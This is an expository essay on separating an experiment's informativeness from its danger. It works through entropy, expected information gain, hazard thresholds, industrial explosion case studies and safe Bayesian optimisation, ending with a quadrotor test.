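# Whether What Makes an Experiment Informative Can Be Separated from What Makes It Dangerous

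## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an experiment, someone intervenes in a thing under controlled conditions and observes what follows. People run experiments because they do not know the result beforehand. Some experiments can also injure people, wreck equipment or release something that nobody can recover, and this danger also seems to come from not knowing the result beforehand. If the same ignorance makes an experiment both informative and dangerous, every step that makes it safer must also make it less informative. But if the danger has a different source, an experimenter may be able to remove it and still learn.

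A metallurgist wants to know the electrical conductivity of a new alloy she has cast, so she passes a small current through a bar of it and reads the voltage. Her guess may be off by a factor of ten, but no value in that range would hurt her. A chemist wants to know whether a new compound he has made detonates when struck, so he puts a few milligrams on an anvil and drops a weight on it. One of the two possible results is an explosion.

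### Two arguments

The argument that there is only one uncertainty has no standard name or single author, but it is easy to reconstruct. Nobody learns anything from an experiment whose result they could already state. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of statistical methods for choosing experiments, treat the result as a random quantity because experimenters who could predict it exactly would have no need to run the experiment. Suppose that a safety officer has to certify the experiment as harmless. To do that honestly, she must know what will happen, but then there is nothing left to find out, so any experiment she can certify is pointless.

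The experimenter only needs to know that the result won't be a bad one. The weak step in the argument is the claim that she must know what will happen, which is much more. She can be sure that a few milliamps through a metal bar will burn nobody without having any idea what the voltmeter will read.

Partial knowledge of this sort is normal in experimental work. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, defines an experiment as an intervention that aims at "a predictable outcome or at least predictable aspects of the outcome", since a set-up that determined nothing about the result would give no evidence of any regularity. This definition is only of limited help to the officer, because Hansson adds that the experimenter need not know in advance which aspects the set-up determines, or how. The chemistry of the new compound may completely determine whether it detonates, but this does not protect the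 chemist standing over the anvil, who may not know the outcome in advance.

The reply about bad results fails in his case. The only bad result is a detonation, so anyone who knows that the result isn't bad also knows the answer to his question.

A different difficulty arises when nobody can list the possible results. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, describe searches at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which physicists look for departures from known physics without aiming at any particular new theory, deliberately favouring the chance of finding something unanticipated. A reviewer cannot check unanticipated results one by one for harm, but she can sometimes rule out whole classes of them. For example, a sealed vessel that holds a kilojoule of energy cannot release two, whatever happens inside. This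 limit does not apply to an organism that feeds and multiplies outside the vessel, so the difficulty remains in that case.

So each argument is right about some experiments, and which one applies depends on how the knowledge researchers want from an experiment is related to the harm they fear from it.

### Outcome, target question, hazard event, threshold

The **outcome** is everything that the experiment produces and records. By convention, Rainforth and colleagues include auxiliary readings, such as those of uncontrolled conditions in the room. For a safety judgement, the outcome must also include fumes and flying glass, even if no instrument logged them. The **target question** is the unknown that the experimenter wants to settle, such as the conductivity of the alloy or the sensitivity of the compound.

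The **hazard event** is the set of outcomes or side effects that someone has declared unacceptable. It either happens or doesn't, and the **danger probability** is the probability that it happens, given what the experimenter believes before starting. Often the hazard event is a measured quantity passing a particular value, the **safety threshold**. If a reaction vessel bursts at 40 bar, the threshold is 40 bar, and a chemist who expects the pressure to reach 25 bar has a **margin** of 15 bar.

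Someone has to decide which outcomes would be unacceptable, and people sometimes skip this step. In 1993 the Israeli Ministry of Transportation raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and in 1995 to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority announced the change as an "experiment". Hansson recounts that it had no study design, evaluation principles or cut-off points for stopping early, that physicians demanded an ethical review but did not get one, and that road deaths rose. If officials had stated a hazard event, such as a certain number of additional deaths in a quarter, they would have had an agreed point at which to reverse the change.

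### Ignorance and chance

The chemist is unsure what the next drop of the weight will do for two reasons. He does not know how sensitive the compound is, though more tests would tell him. And even if he knew its sensitivity perfectly, identical blows might set off one sample and not the next, because no two samples pack in quite the same way. Statisticians and engineers call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic* and the second *aleatoric* (or aleatory). Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin, since no further data will get a forecast of heads past 50 per cent (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026).

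Whether an outcome counts as chance therefore depends partly on the chosen model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a model that tracks more variables can in principle explain what looks like irreducible noise in a simpler one. Suppose the compound detonates in 30 per cent of trials. A chemist who records crystal size may find that large crystals nearly always detonate and small ones almost never do. A reviewer should therefore ask what else the experimenter could have measured before accepting that a danger is "just chance".

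The phrase "more data" can also mislead. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that particle physicists tend to take it to mean repeating the same experiment, whereas people in risk assessment take it to mean collecting different types of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that repeating the same kind of observation can teach nothing about a question that a different kind would settle. In Young's example, a hidden fair coin has already landed. Observations in one region are random and unconnected to the coin, while a single observation in a second region reveals it. Someone who samples only the first region can collect a million observations and still know nothing about the second. Young also works out a noisy version in which a small share of the observations comes from the second region. The experimenter then learns, but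 slowly. If the share is one in a thousand, it takes something like a thousand observations to learn much.

Young writes about machine-learning predictions, but the example also applies to safety. The first region could be the low settings at which everyone is content to run the equipment, and the second the high settings that nobody has tried. A long record of safe operation at the low settings may then be no evidence about the high ones, and the only observation that would help, a run at the high settings, might cause harm. The example is extreme because Young gave the two regions nothing in common. In most physical systems neighbouring settings behave alike, and much of the work on safe exploration assumes this, but data from the low settings alone cannot confirm the assumption.

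The probability of danger depends on both ignorance and chance, which require different remedies. Preliminary tests reduce ignorance but not chance. If a chemist already knows that three blows in ten will set off a compound, another preliminary test won't help, and he should put up a blast shield instead.

### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare what can be learned with what can go wrong, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon supplied the standard one in 1948, in his *Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He wanted a quantity that changes smoothly with the probabilities, that grows with the number of equally likely possibilities, and that comes out the same whether one makes a choice all at once or in stages. Up to the choice of unit, only one formula meets these conditions. He called it *entropy*:

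$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain.

In the opening examples, if the metallurgist divides the plausible range of conductivity into eight equally likely bands, her uncertainty is 3 bits. The chemist's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit, so the metallurgist's harmless experiment has the more uncertain result.

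Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure to the choice of experiments. Write $T$ for the answer to the target question and $Y$ for the outcome. The **expected information gain** is the entropy of $T$ before the experiment, minus the entropy that will remain, on average, once the experimenter has seen $Y$:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(T) - H(T \mid Y)$$

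Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, also give it the other way round:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$$

The expected information gain from an experiment can be written as the uncertainty about its outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the question being studied.

A coin example illustrates both formulas. A drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone takes one out without looking, and the target question $T$ is which coin it is. Before any toss, the uncertainty about $T$ is 1 bit. One toss shows tails with probability 1/4, in which case the coin must be the fair one and no uncertainty remains. It shows heads with probability 3/4, in which case the two-headed coin has probability 2/3 and 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits,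 so the expected gain is 0.31 bits. The second formula gives the same figure. The toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and for someone who knew which coin it was, an average of 0.5 bits would remain (1 bit for the fair coin, 0 for the other), so the difference is again 0.31 bits.

When everyone knows a coin is fair, the outcome of a toss is more uncertain than in the previous example, at one bit. The information gain is still zero, because there was no open question about the coin.

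The opening premise of the argument that there is only one uncertainty still holds. When the possible outcomes are discrete, the information gained can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, so a fully predictable experiment provides no information. But the converse is false, because however uncertain an outcome is, it may provide no information about the target question. Only part of the uncertainty in the outcome is informative, and the definitions don't require the danger to come from that part.

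The gain also depends on which question the experimenter picks. Huan and colleagues consider placing a single sensor to study a substance that spreads and drifts from an unknown source, and they warn that the best design for learning about one quantity can differ drastically from the best design for learning about another. An experimenter who leaves the question vague therefore cannot say how much information a safer design would give up.

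The formula contains no term for harm. Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and for that purpose the omission is reasonable. It matters more when software chooses the experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) confirms that expected information gain is still a widely adopted objective. A program that maximises only expected information gain will choose a test that could destroy the building over a harmless one that scores a tenth of a bit less. Huan and colleagues describe a more general scheme in which the designer may score each outcome by any measure of value. This makes it possible to subtract harm from information, but someone has to decide how many bits to subtract for an injury.

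### Risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. For a single hazard event, the simplest summary is the product of the two, the expected harm. A one-in-ten chance of cracking a $100 crucible and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million fire both have an expected harm of $10, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. It is therefore better to state the probability and size separately, especially when the larger harm would be irreparable.

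Researchers often don't know how likely a study is to cause harm. Matthew Salganik discusses this problem in *Making decisions in the face of uncertainty*, a passage from his social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. He considers Encore, a project that measured web censorship by causing people's browsers to request pages from other sites. The researchers could not know beforehand how likely such a request was to bring the police to someone's door, and the probability is still not generally known because they did not publicly track harms. Salganik instead compares the study's risks with those people run every day. The first version of Encore requested sensitive pages, such as those of banned political groups, and failed that comparison in some countries. A revised version passed because it requested only Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, as ordinary browsing does all the time, although nobody had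 estimated the probability of harm.

This is an example of the reply about bad results. The researchers did not know which requests would fail, but they could still judge that making them added little to anyone's ordinary risk. However, the revised Encore could no longer test whether a government was blocking the banned groups' pages, which were the risky ones to request.

### Who has to judge, and in what order

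The experimenter knows the apparatus best and can redesign it, but also wants the result. A review board has only a written plan, which it can approve, refuse or ask to have changed. Salganik points out that stopping a study is also a risk, since the knowledge it would have produced might have helped people. The builder of a **discovery agent**, an AI system that chooses experiments itself, is in the hardest position of the three, because the builder must fix the rules before anyone knows which experiments the system will propose, and perhaps no person will review each one.

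All of them can work through the judgement in the same order. This order follows from what each step requires, and no professional body has prescribed it.

1. Write down the target question and the hazard event as two separate unknowns.
2. Work out how they are related, that is, how much an answer to one would reveal about the other.
3. Choose a method that fits. If the danger has a measurement of its own, monitor that. If the quantity under study is itself the danger, start from a setting known to be safe and move outward. If a single trial could do irreversible harm, look for a surrogate experiment, one that bears on the same question with the hazard removed or reduced, and be ready to find none.
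4. Estimate the risk that remains if the model behind the first three steps is wrong.

Before setting limits on what a discovery agent may do, its builder also has to establish what anyone can guarantee about a system that learns from its mistakes but cannot undo some of them.

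## Write down what may be learned and what may go wrong

A chemist wants to know how much a new reaction heats its mixture. She plans to run it in a sealed vessel, which she expects to burst if the temperature rises by more than 80 kelvins (K). Before choosing a method, she should write down in her notebook the target question (how much the temperature rises) and the hazard event (the vessel bursts).

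Researchers in safe optimisation, where a program looks for good settings while avoiding harmful ones, keep the same two entries. In their survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) write the quantity of interest as one function and each safety quantity as another, with its own threshold. Problems in which the two functions coincide are a special case. They also distinguish safety limits from feasibility limits. A setting that breaks a feasibility limit is useless but does no serious harm, whereas one that breaks a safety limit may wreck the equipment or kill someone. A failed synthesis therefore doesn't belong in the hazard entry.

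Two further points from the survey belong in the notebook. In some applications nobody knows the safety threshold beforehand, so the chemist should note whether her 80 K came from a pressure test or a guess. She should also write down how many hazard events she could accept. Someone running simulations may accept dozens of crashes, but even one burst vessel in an occupied room is unacceptable.

### How much the hazard event can reveal

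Once the chemist has written both entries, she can work out how much information she would give up by insisting on a low danger probability. Let $T$ be the answer to the target question and $Y$ the outcome, as before. Let $D$ be 1 if the hazard event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the danger probability. The expected information gain is also called the *mutual information* between $T$ and $Y$, written $I(T;Y)$.

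Suppose the result reaches her in two parts. First a colleague telephones and tells her only whether the hazard event happened. Later the full record arrives. Together, the call and the record reduce her uncertainty about $T$ by $H(T) - H(T \mid Y, D)$ on average. Subtracting and adding $H(T \mid D)$, the uncertainty that remains after the call, splits this into two pieces:

$$H(T) - H(T \mid Y, D) = \big[H(T) - H(T \mid D)\big] + \big[H(T \mid D) - H(T \mid Y, D)\big]$$

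In the notation of mutual information, this is the *chain rule*:

$$I(T; Y, D) = I(T; D) + I(T; Y \mid D)$$

The first term on the right is how much she can expect to learn from the call, and the second is how much more she can expect to learn from the record once she has had the call.

The call cannot be worth more than the uncertainty it removes. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(T;D)$ also equals $H(D) - H(D \mid T)$. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable is never negative, and therefore

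$$I(T; D) \le H(D) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expression on the right is the *binary entropy* of the danger probability.

One step remains. The outcome covers everything the experiment produces and records, so the full record already shows whether the hazard event happened, and $I(T;Y,D)$ is the same as $I(T;Y)$. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a treatment of learning agents in terms of information, gives the general rule: if one variable determines a second, the second cannot provide more information about a third than the first does. The result is

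$$\mathrm{EIG} = I(T; D) + I(T; Y \mid D), \qquad I(T;D) \le H(D)$$

A limit on the probability of danger therefore limits what the trial can reveal through the hazard event itself, but it does not limit the second term.

All of this is standard mathematics. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) lists the chain rule among textbook results. It also proves Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify an unknown correctly from limited data, by splitting off a yes-or-no event and bounding its contribution by its binary entropy. The event in that proof is a wrong guess, and this report applies the same algebra to accidents.

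| Danger probability | Most that the hazard event can reveal per trial, on average (bits) | Fewest trials that could reveal 1 bit this way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 |

The last column follows because the joint entropy of several trials is at most the sum of their separate entropies. When the probability of danger is one in a thousand, an experimenter needs at least 88 trials for each bit learned from accidents or their absence.

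The table is symmetric about a probability of one half. A danger probability of 0.999 also gives 0.011 bits, because someone who is nearly sure the vessel will burst learns almost nothing when it does. So low entropy for the hazard event is not evidence of safety.

People who investigate accidents learn a great deal from them, which justifies a thorough investigation but is a poor reason to risk an accident. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) points out that mutual information is a property of the whole experiment, averaged over everything that might happen. An accident with a probability of one in a thousand can provide up to about 10 bits if it occurs. The other 999 times, its absence reveals almost nothing, so the average is at most 0.011 bits.

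The second term in the chain rule is also an average, which weights readings from trials without an accident by $1-p$ and readings from trials with one by $p$. A trial with an accident may not produce a reading. Kim and colleagues describe problems in which an unsafe trial shows only that something crossed the threshold, not by how much, and others in which it also prevents any measurement of the quantity of interest.

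### A reaction that heats its vessel

The chemist can now put numbers to her own trial. She believes that the temperature rise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 40 K and a spread, or standard deviation, of 10 K. Her thermometer has a typical error of 1 K. When both the unknown and the measurement error are normal, the gain has a simple formula, which Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, write in terms of the ratio of signal to noise. With $\sigma$ for the spread and $s$ for the measurement error, it is

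$$I(T;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)$$

For a spread of 10 K and an error of 1 K, this gives 3.3 bits. Each bit halves the spread of her belief, so 3.3 bits narrow it from 10 K to about 1 K.

The danger needs a different calculation. The 80 K threshold is 40 K above the mean, or four times the spread, and a normally distributed quantity is at least that far above its mean about 3 times in 100,000.

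The table below shows what happens when she changes one or two of the numbers. The last column is the part of the gain that comes through the hazard event. It equals the full binary entropy here, because the true rise determines whether the vessel bursts.

| Mean rise | Spread | Threshold | Expected gain (bits) | Danger probability | Gain through the hazard event (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
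| 40 K | 10 K | 80 K | 3.3 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.0005 |
| 40 K | 30 K | 80 K | 4.9 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 60 K | 10 K | 80 K | 3.3 | 2.3% | 0.16 |
| 40 K | 30 K | 160 K | 4.9 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.0005 |

(The expected gain counts the thermometer reading alone. Seeing whether the vessel burst would add less than 0.02 bits in any row.)

If she knows less about the reaction, so that her spread is 30 K, the trial becomes both more informative and more dangerous. The argument that there is only one uncertainty is right to that extent. But if she keeps the spread at 10 K and expects a rise of 60 K, the probability of danger increases about 700-fold while the gain stays the same. The margin affects only the danger because neither the mean nor the threshold appears in the formula for the gain.

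In the last row she knows no more than in the second, but she has bought a vessel that withstands a rise of 160 K. The trial still yields 4.9 bits, and the danger drops back to 3 in 100,000. She could also buy a better thermometer. With an error of 0.5 K instead of 1 K, the trial in the first row would yield 4.3 bits with no change in the danger.

Even in the second row, where the danger is 9 per cent, she would learn little from the accident. Of the 4.9 bits, 0.44 come from finding out whether the rise passed 80 K, about 4.2 from thermometer readings in runs that stay below 80 K, and about 0.3 from readings above it. If a burst destroys the thermometer, she loses the last 0.3 bits.

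An uncertain threshold makes the experiment more dangerous, but she learns nothing more about the reaction. Suppose she holds her first belief about the rise again, and the vessel bursts at a rise of 80 K, give or take 10 K. The danger probability is now about 2 in 1,000, some 70 times what it was, and the thermometer still gives 3.3 bits. The strength of the vessel is what Rainforth and colleagues call a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that the model needs but that the experimenter has no interest in learning about. A program that scores experiments only by what they reveal about the temperature rise would give no credit for testing the vessel first, although that test would remove most of the danger.

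The chain rule doesn't guarantee that a safer design will preserve the second term. Suppose the chemist dilutes the mixture tenfold and the rise shrinks in proportion, to 4 K with a spread of 1 K. The danger nearly disappears, but the gain drops from 3.3 bits to 0.5 because the spread is now no larger than the thermometer's error. The two gains are comparable because, as Huan and colleagues note, rescaling an unknown leaves the expected information gain unchanged. A thermometer with an error of 0.1 K would restore the full 3.3 bits, so the chemist lost information because the signal was weak, not because danger became unlikely. Reviewers who hear that a safer version "wouldn't tell us anything" should ask whether a better instrument would recover the information.

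### Four ways the question and the hazard can be related

The telephone call is also a practical test. The chemist can imagine hearing only that the hazard event has happened, and ask whether she would change her estimate of the answer. She can also ask the reverse, whether learning the answer would change her estimate of the danger. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* notes that mutual information has the same value in either direction, although the two directions have different interpretations, so she can use whichever is easier to imagine.

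**The hazard is independent of the target.** A metallurgist measures the conductivity of an alloy in a bath of liquid nitrogen. The hazard event is that evaporating nitrogen displaces the air in the room and someone passes out. She would learn nothing about the alloy from knowing whether this happened, so $I(T;D)$ is zero, and it would be zero even if the danger probability were one half. Ventilating the room costs money but doesn't reduce what she learns about the alloy.

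**The target and the hazard are the same quantity, but the threshold is far away.** The chemist's original trial is of this kind, which she can tell by dividing the margin by the spread to get four. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ratio. It treats "safe or unsafe" as a yes-or-no variable whose entropy falls as the predicted value moves away from the threshold and as the uncertainty around the prediction shrinks. A dangerous result would overturn the chemist's whole estimate, whereas in the nitrogen example it would teach the metallurgist nothing about her question. The chemist is almost certain not to get such a result, but only if her spread is accurate. An error in the spread can make the danger probability badly wrong.

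**The target and the hazard are the same quantity, and the threshold lies in the plausible range.** With a spread of 30 K, a rise of 80 K would be high but not astonishing. A simple check is to ask the experimenter what range of results wouldn't surprise her and see whether the threshold falls inside it. If it does, running the trial at full strength is substantially dangerous, though most of what she wants to know still lies below the threshold. She can first widen the margin or reduce the spread, perhaps with milder trials if results at one setting help predict results at another.

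**The target question is the hazard event itself.** The chemist with the anvil wants to know whether his compound detonates, which is also the hazard he fears. $T$ and $D$ are therefore the same variable, the second term of the chain rule is zero, and the binary entropy caps the whole gain. The trial yields 1 bit if he thinks the probability of detonation is one half, but only 0.011 bits if he thinks it is one in a thousand, and no instrument can increase either figure. A program that maximises expected information gain on such a question will choose the trial whose danger probability is closest to one half.

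To tell whether what may be learned and what may go wrong are the same event, it helps to write each entry as a yes-or-no sentence and see whether the sentences match. If a chemist who wants to know whether a compound detonates writes the hazard as "the compound detonates", the entries match, and he can't get a positive result without the harm. If he writes "a detonation injures someone", they no longer match, and he can test a few milligrams behind a blast shield, where the compound may well detonate but almost certainly won't hurt him. Rewording wouldn't help someone who wanted to release a new organism to find out whether it spreads through the wild, because the spread itself would be the harm.

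Changing the question can also move an experiment from one category to another. If the chemist with the vessel asked "does the rise exceed 80 K?" instead of "how large is the rise?", she would be asking about the hazard event itself. Given her original belief, the trial would then be expected to yield 0.0005 bits of information instead of 3.3.

### How the entries go wrong

The chain rule applies to whatever hazard event the experimenter has written down. It gives no warning about one she has omitted.

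On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. Hall, Nikityn and colleagues record in *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition* that the explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public in neighbouring businesses. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reported that T2 was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive when operators noticed a cooling problem. When the Board tested the recipe, it found that the reaction T2 intended produced heat, and that a second heat-producing reaction started above 390 °F. According to Claims Journal (2009), that was only slightly higher than the normal production temperature.

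T2 was therefore operating close to a threshold it didn't know existed. The CSB noted several near-misses in earlier production. Even without them, 174 completed batches would mostly have been evidence of how often the cooling failed, and would have provided little evidence of what the mixture would do after a failure.

Something similar happened in November 2024 at Givaudan Sense Colour in Louisville, Kentucky, where a reactor making caramel colouring exploded and killed two workers. The Board's tests showed that both the mixture and the sugar by itself could run away within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure, so normal operation left no margin (Insurance Journal, *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky*, 2025). The final report concluded that the company had not recognised that this could happen and that the pressure relief system was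 not built for such a reaction (Insurance Journal, *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says*, 2026).

The companies were running production at both plants and did not think of it as experimenting. But the Board found both hazards by testing the ingredients afterwards, which suggests that the companies could have found them beforehand. For a chemical experiment, the hazard entry should cover the unintended reactions that each ingredient and mixture can undergo, and the temperature at which each reaction starts.

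Another mistake is to list the right hazard but wrongly treat it as independent of the target. Suppose a chemist is screening new catalysts and expects half of them to be active. She estimates a 10 per cent risk of overheating in each trial, whether or not the catalyst is active. In fact, inactive catalysts never overheat, and active ones overheat in 20 per cent of trials. Her estimate is correct on average for the first round. But she takes only the active catalysts into the second round, where the risk is 20 per cent, twice what she wrote down.

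If she discards every trial that overheated, she will also underestimate how many catalysts work, because only 44 per cent of the remaining trials involve an active one. She would have caught the mistake with the telephone test, since on hearing that a trial had overheated, she would have known at once that the catalyst was active.

The third mistake is to read the danger probability, 3 in 100,000, as a count of burst vessels. For the chemist with the sealed vessel, it describes what she believes before the trial, which Huan and colleagues would call a state of knowledge. Her reaction may have one fixed temperature rise that she does not know. If that rise is 85 K, every vessel of this type will burst, however small her danger probability was. A colleague who knows more about the reaction could correctly assign a very different probability to the same apparatus bursting.

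The figure of 3 in 100,000 would be a frequency if she already knew that the average rise was 40 K and that individual batches scattered around it by 10 K. If the rise is fixed but unknown, the probability of any burst in a thousand identical runs is still 3 in 100,000, because either every run bursts or none does. If the batches scatter independently, the probability of at least one burst is about 3 per cent.

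Whether the spread comes from ignorance or from scatter between batches also changes how much she can learn. If it is all scatter, she already knows the typical rise, and a trial teaches her nothing about it. Suppose instead that the spread combines 6 K of ignorance with 8 K of scatter. Their squares add, so the total is 10 K, and the danger of a single run is still 3 in 100,000. But one run now yields only 0.3 bits about the typical rise, compared with 3.3 bits when all of the spread was ignorance. Both kinds of spread raise the danger, but only ignorance about the target adds to the information. The chemist should therefore enter the spread as two numbers, one for how unsure she is of the typical rise and one for how much the batches differ.

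## When the danger has its own measurement

A chemist wants to find the feed rate that gives the best yield from a reaction in a sealed vessel that bursts at 40 bar. Feeding faster may raise the yield, but it may also raise the pressure. She weighs the product after every run and a gauge records the peak pressure, so the target question and the hazard event each have their own measurement, and she doesn't have to guess one from the other.

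Engineers who tune robots are often in this position. They use *safe Bayesian optimisation*, in which a program models both quantities from earlier runs and chooses the settings for each new run from those the model predicts are safe.

### Two functions and a safe set

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) write the two quantities as functions of the setting $x$. The program maximises $f(x)$, while $s(x)$ must not fall below zero. For the chemist, $x$ is the feed rate, $f$ is the yield and $s$ is the margin, 40 bar minus the peak pressure. From here on, $s$ is this safety function, not the measurement error in the earlier thermometer formula. Each run gives her one noisy reading of each function at one setting.

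To predict the settings she hasn't tried, she models each function as a **Gaussian process**, which gives every setting a predicted value and an uncertainty. She first chooses a *kernel*, a formula $k(x,x')$ for how closely the values at two settings go together. The connection is strong for neighbouring settings and fades with distance. After $n$ runs, with the readings in a list $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction and its variance are

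$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_\nu^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_\nu^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each tried setting, and $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings. The variance depends only on where she took those readings, not on their values.

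The **safe set** contains every setting whose lower confidence bound on $s$ clears the threshold, plus those already admitted:

$$S_n = \{x : \mu_n^s(x) - \beta_n\,\sigma_n^s(x) \ge 0\} \cup S_{n-1}$$

The number $\beta_n$ sets how cautious she is. A larger value widens the interval around each prediction and admits fewer settings.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) limits the next run to two groups of settings within this set. *Maximisers* are settings that could still be the best, because the upper bound on $f$ there is at least as high as the highest lower bound anywhere in the set. *Expanders* are settings where a very good reading of $s$ would let the program add new settings to the set. The program picks the setting from these two groups with the widest interval for either function. Yields are in percentage points and margins are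 in bar, so someone has to put them on comparable scales first.

### Three runs

The chemist has often run the reaction at 10 ml a minute without trouble, and this is her **safe seed**. Before the first measured run, she gives every feed rate a margin of 0 bar with a spread of 10, and she lets the connection between feed rates fade over about 4 ml a minute:

$$k(x,x') = 100\,e^{-(x-x')^2/32}$$

Her gauge has a typical error of 1 bar. She sets $\beta$ to 2 and changes the feed rate in steps of 1 ml a minute. She uses the same kernel for the yield, starting from 50 per cent with a spread of 10 points and an error of 1 point.

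At 10 ml a minute the pressure peaks at 25 bar, which leaves a margin of 15 bar. To see whether she may try 12, she works out the kernel value between the two rates, which is 88.25. The predicted margin is 88.25/101 × 15 = 13.1 bar. The variance is 100 − 88.25²/101 = 22.9, so the spread is 4.8 bar and the lower bound is 13.1 − 2 × 4.8 = 3.5 bar. The same calculation for 13 ml a minute gives a lower bound of −2.0 bar, so the safe set stops at 12. Within the safe set, the uncertainty is greatest at 12, so she runs that rate next.

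| Run | Feed rate (ml/min) | Peak pressure (bar) | Yield | Highest rate now in the safe set | Lower bound on margin there (bar) | Lower bound one step further (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 45% | 12 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 55% | 14 | 0.6 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 14 | 35 | 58% | 14 | 3.3 | −1.7 |

After the third run the set stops growing. The model predicts a margin of 1.9 bar at 15 ml a minute, so the vessel would probably hold, but the interval still includes negative margins. Repeating the run at 14 would not add 15 to the set if the margin there kept averaging 5 bar. The yield at 15 could be anywhere from about 54 to 61 per cent, compared with a predicted 58 per cent at 14. She may be missing a better setting, but she can't find out without accepting more danger.

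As with the thermometer, she learns far more from the reading than from whether the vessel bursts. Before the second run, the probability of a burst at 12 ml a minute was about 0.3 per cent, so finding out whether it happened was worth at most 0.03 bits. The gauge reading was worth 2.3 bits of information about the margin at that setting.

Bottero and colleagues build their selection rule on this. Their program picks the safe setting whose reading should reveal most about whether some other setting, still outside the safe set, is safe. This need not be the setting with the widest interval. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, first uses runs only to enlarge the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. The chemist would watch the gauge until the set stopped growing, and only then try to improve the yield. She would never have to weigh learning about pressure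 against learning about yield, but she might use up runs measuring the pressure at feed rates that no one would want.

### What the guarantee needs

Bottero and colleagues show that, for a suitable $\beta_n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in the safe set really is safe in every round. The user chooses $\delta$, such as 0.01. The result holds under four conditions.

The program must start with at least one setting known to be safe, because otherwise it has nothing to choose from. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics a simulation or an expert can often supply a setting that is safe but performs badly, which is enough to begin.

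Each run must also return a reading of $s$. If the gauge fails, the chemist may still learn the yield, but she has no new grounds for going further.

The third condition is a **regularity assumption**, which limits how abruptly $s$ can change. In most of this work, it is a bound $B$ on the *norm* of $s$ with respect to the kernel. The norm is small for functions that vary gently on the kernel's scale and large for functions that vary more widely or quickly. A simpler form is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope $s$ can have.

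Finally, the user needs a bound on the measurement noise. If the gauge can be off by 10 bar, a reading of 25 bar doesn't show that the pressure is safe.

The chemist's choice of $\beta = 2$ does not meet the standard. If her model is right, each admitted setting, considered alone, has about a 97.7 per cent probability of being safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who also used 2, describe a constant $\beta$ as roughly limiting the probability of failure in each round. If she made 20 runs at the edge of the safe set, each with an independent 2.3 per cent chance of a burst, the probability of at least one burst would be 37 per cent.

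### Tests on a flying robot

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried their method on a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, while overhead cameras tracked its position. The program adjusted two numbers in the flight controller, and each trial was a short flight.

In one set of flights the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways within five seconds, and the program looked for the settings that gave the smallest average error in position. At first the researchers counted a setting as safe if this error was small enough. This had worked with a simpler controller, whose performance score also penalised violent movements. In 30 flights with that controller, the program had found a much better setting without trying any that scored below the safety threshold.

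It failed with the new controller. The settings that moved the quadrotor fastest had small position errors, so the program classed them as safe, but they also amplified measurement noise and made the aircraft unstable. The researchers stopped after the first serious crash.

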